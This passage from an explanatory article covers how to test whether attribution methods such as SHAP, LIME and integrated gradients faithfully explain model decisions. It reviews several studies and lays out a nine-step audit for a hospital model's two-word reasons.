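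The fault was in Captum, the software library they used, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Moving the step reduced the error to zero. This is a good reason to test the software before interpreting its output, because a bug like this could look like an interesting disagreement between methods.

Hand-built networks may behave differently from trained ones, though. On a task where some features cancel others, integrated gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 with the hand-built network and 0.060 with a trained one. Lee and colleagues also derived the "correct" attributions by replacing features with a baseline, usually zero, so the attributions depend on that choice.

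Metamorphic tests check whether an explanation and the model's outputs change together as they should, so they don't need correct attributions for comparison. Besides testing order and proportion, Spieker and colleagues compared models with nearly equal accuracy. If SHAP names different top features for two models, each model's output should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model's output does. This failed for 76% of such pairs on house values and 66% on wine ratings, close to the result for random attributions. So most of the differences between explanations did not reflect the expected difference in the models' behaviour.

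LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every model, so this test seldom applied to it. The models may have shared a top feature, or LIME may have missed their differences. A program that always returned the same feature would look just as consistent.

Stability scores have a similar weakness. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar SHAP values were across texts with the same label, where 1 means identical in pattern and 0 means unrelated. For the language model BERT, replacing some words in film reviews with synonyms lowered the average from 0.110 to 0.095. RoBERTa, a related model, had the most stable explanations on these reviews (0.200) but the lowest fidelity.

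This is weak evidence about how stability relates to faithfulness, because the paper defines fidelity in two ways. Its stability score also compares different reviews, and two positive reviews can be positive for different reasons. Comparing each review with its own paraphrase would be more informative.

You's results show why a faithfulness test should edit inputs differently from the explanation method it evaluates. On ImageNet, the test deleted the same image patches that KernelSHAP deleted to compute its attributions. KernelSHAP's ranking had a correlation of 0.447 with the test results, compared with 0.379 for You's method. On artificial pictures of birds, where the test replaced body parts in a different way from KernelSHAP, the correlations were 0.299 for KernelSHAP and 0.406 for You's method.

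### A workable audit

Suppose a hospital's software prints two words as the reason for each "urgent" decision. The hospital could audit these reasons as follows:

1. Decide whether the reason claims that the decision depends on the two words or that they are enough, and choose comprehensiveness or sufficiency accordingly. Record the model version, whether the output is a probability or log-odds, and what replaces a missing word. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting such assumptions because an attribution has no meaning without them.

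2. Run the explanation software on a model with known attributions, such as a scorecard. Then plant single-word, "either" and "both" rules in the hospital's own model, if it accepts instructions. Report how often the model obeyed as well as how often the method found the words.

3. Draw about 200 real notes at random, including some that the model got wrong, and score the two-word reasons.

4. Score many random pairs of words from each note and average the results. Also score a constant baseline that uses the same ranking of words for every patient, chosen on separate notes. For each new note, it picks the two highest-ranked words that occur there. If this baseline does as well as the explanation method, calculating attributions for each patient adds little.

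5. Put a confidence interval around the difference between the method and each baseline on the same notes. Suppose the average difference is 0.03 and it varies between notes with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 200 notes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.058. With 100 notes, it would include zero.

6. Treat each note as one case, even if several models or questions use it. In Delaunay's comparison of log-odds KernelSHAP with leave-one-out, pooling such repeated results gave a p-value of 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. Counting each of the 100 inputs once gave 6.5 × 10⁻⁶. The conclusion survived, but a closer comparison might not have.

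7. Repeat the test with another kind of edit. A clinician could rewrite 30 of the notes so that a low blood pressure becomes normal and the rest still makes sense. If the method's lead over random words disappears on these notes, the earlier result probably came from broken sentences.

8. Run the explanation again with new random samples and on paraphrased notes, and count how often the two words change. Report this next to the faithfulness score, since the constant baseline will be very stable whether or not its words matter.

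9. Ask nurses whether the reasons are clear and medically sensible, but keep their ratings out of the faithfulness score.
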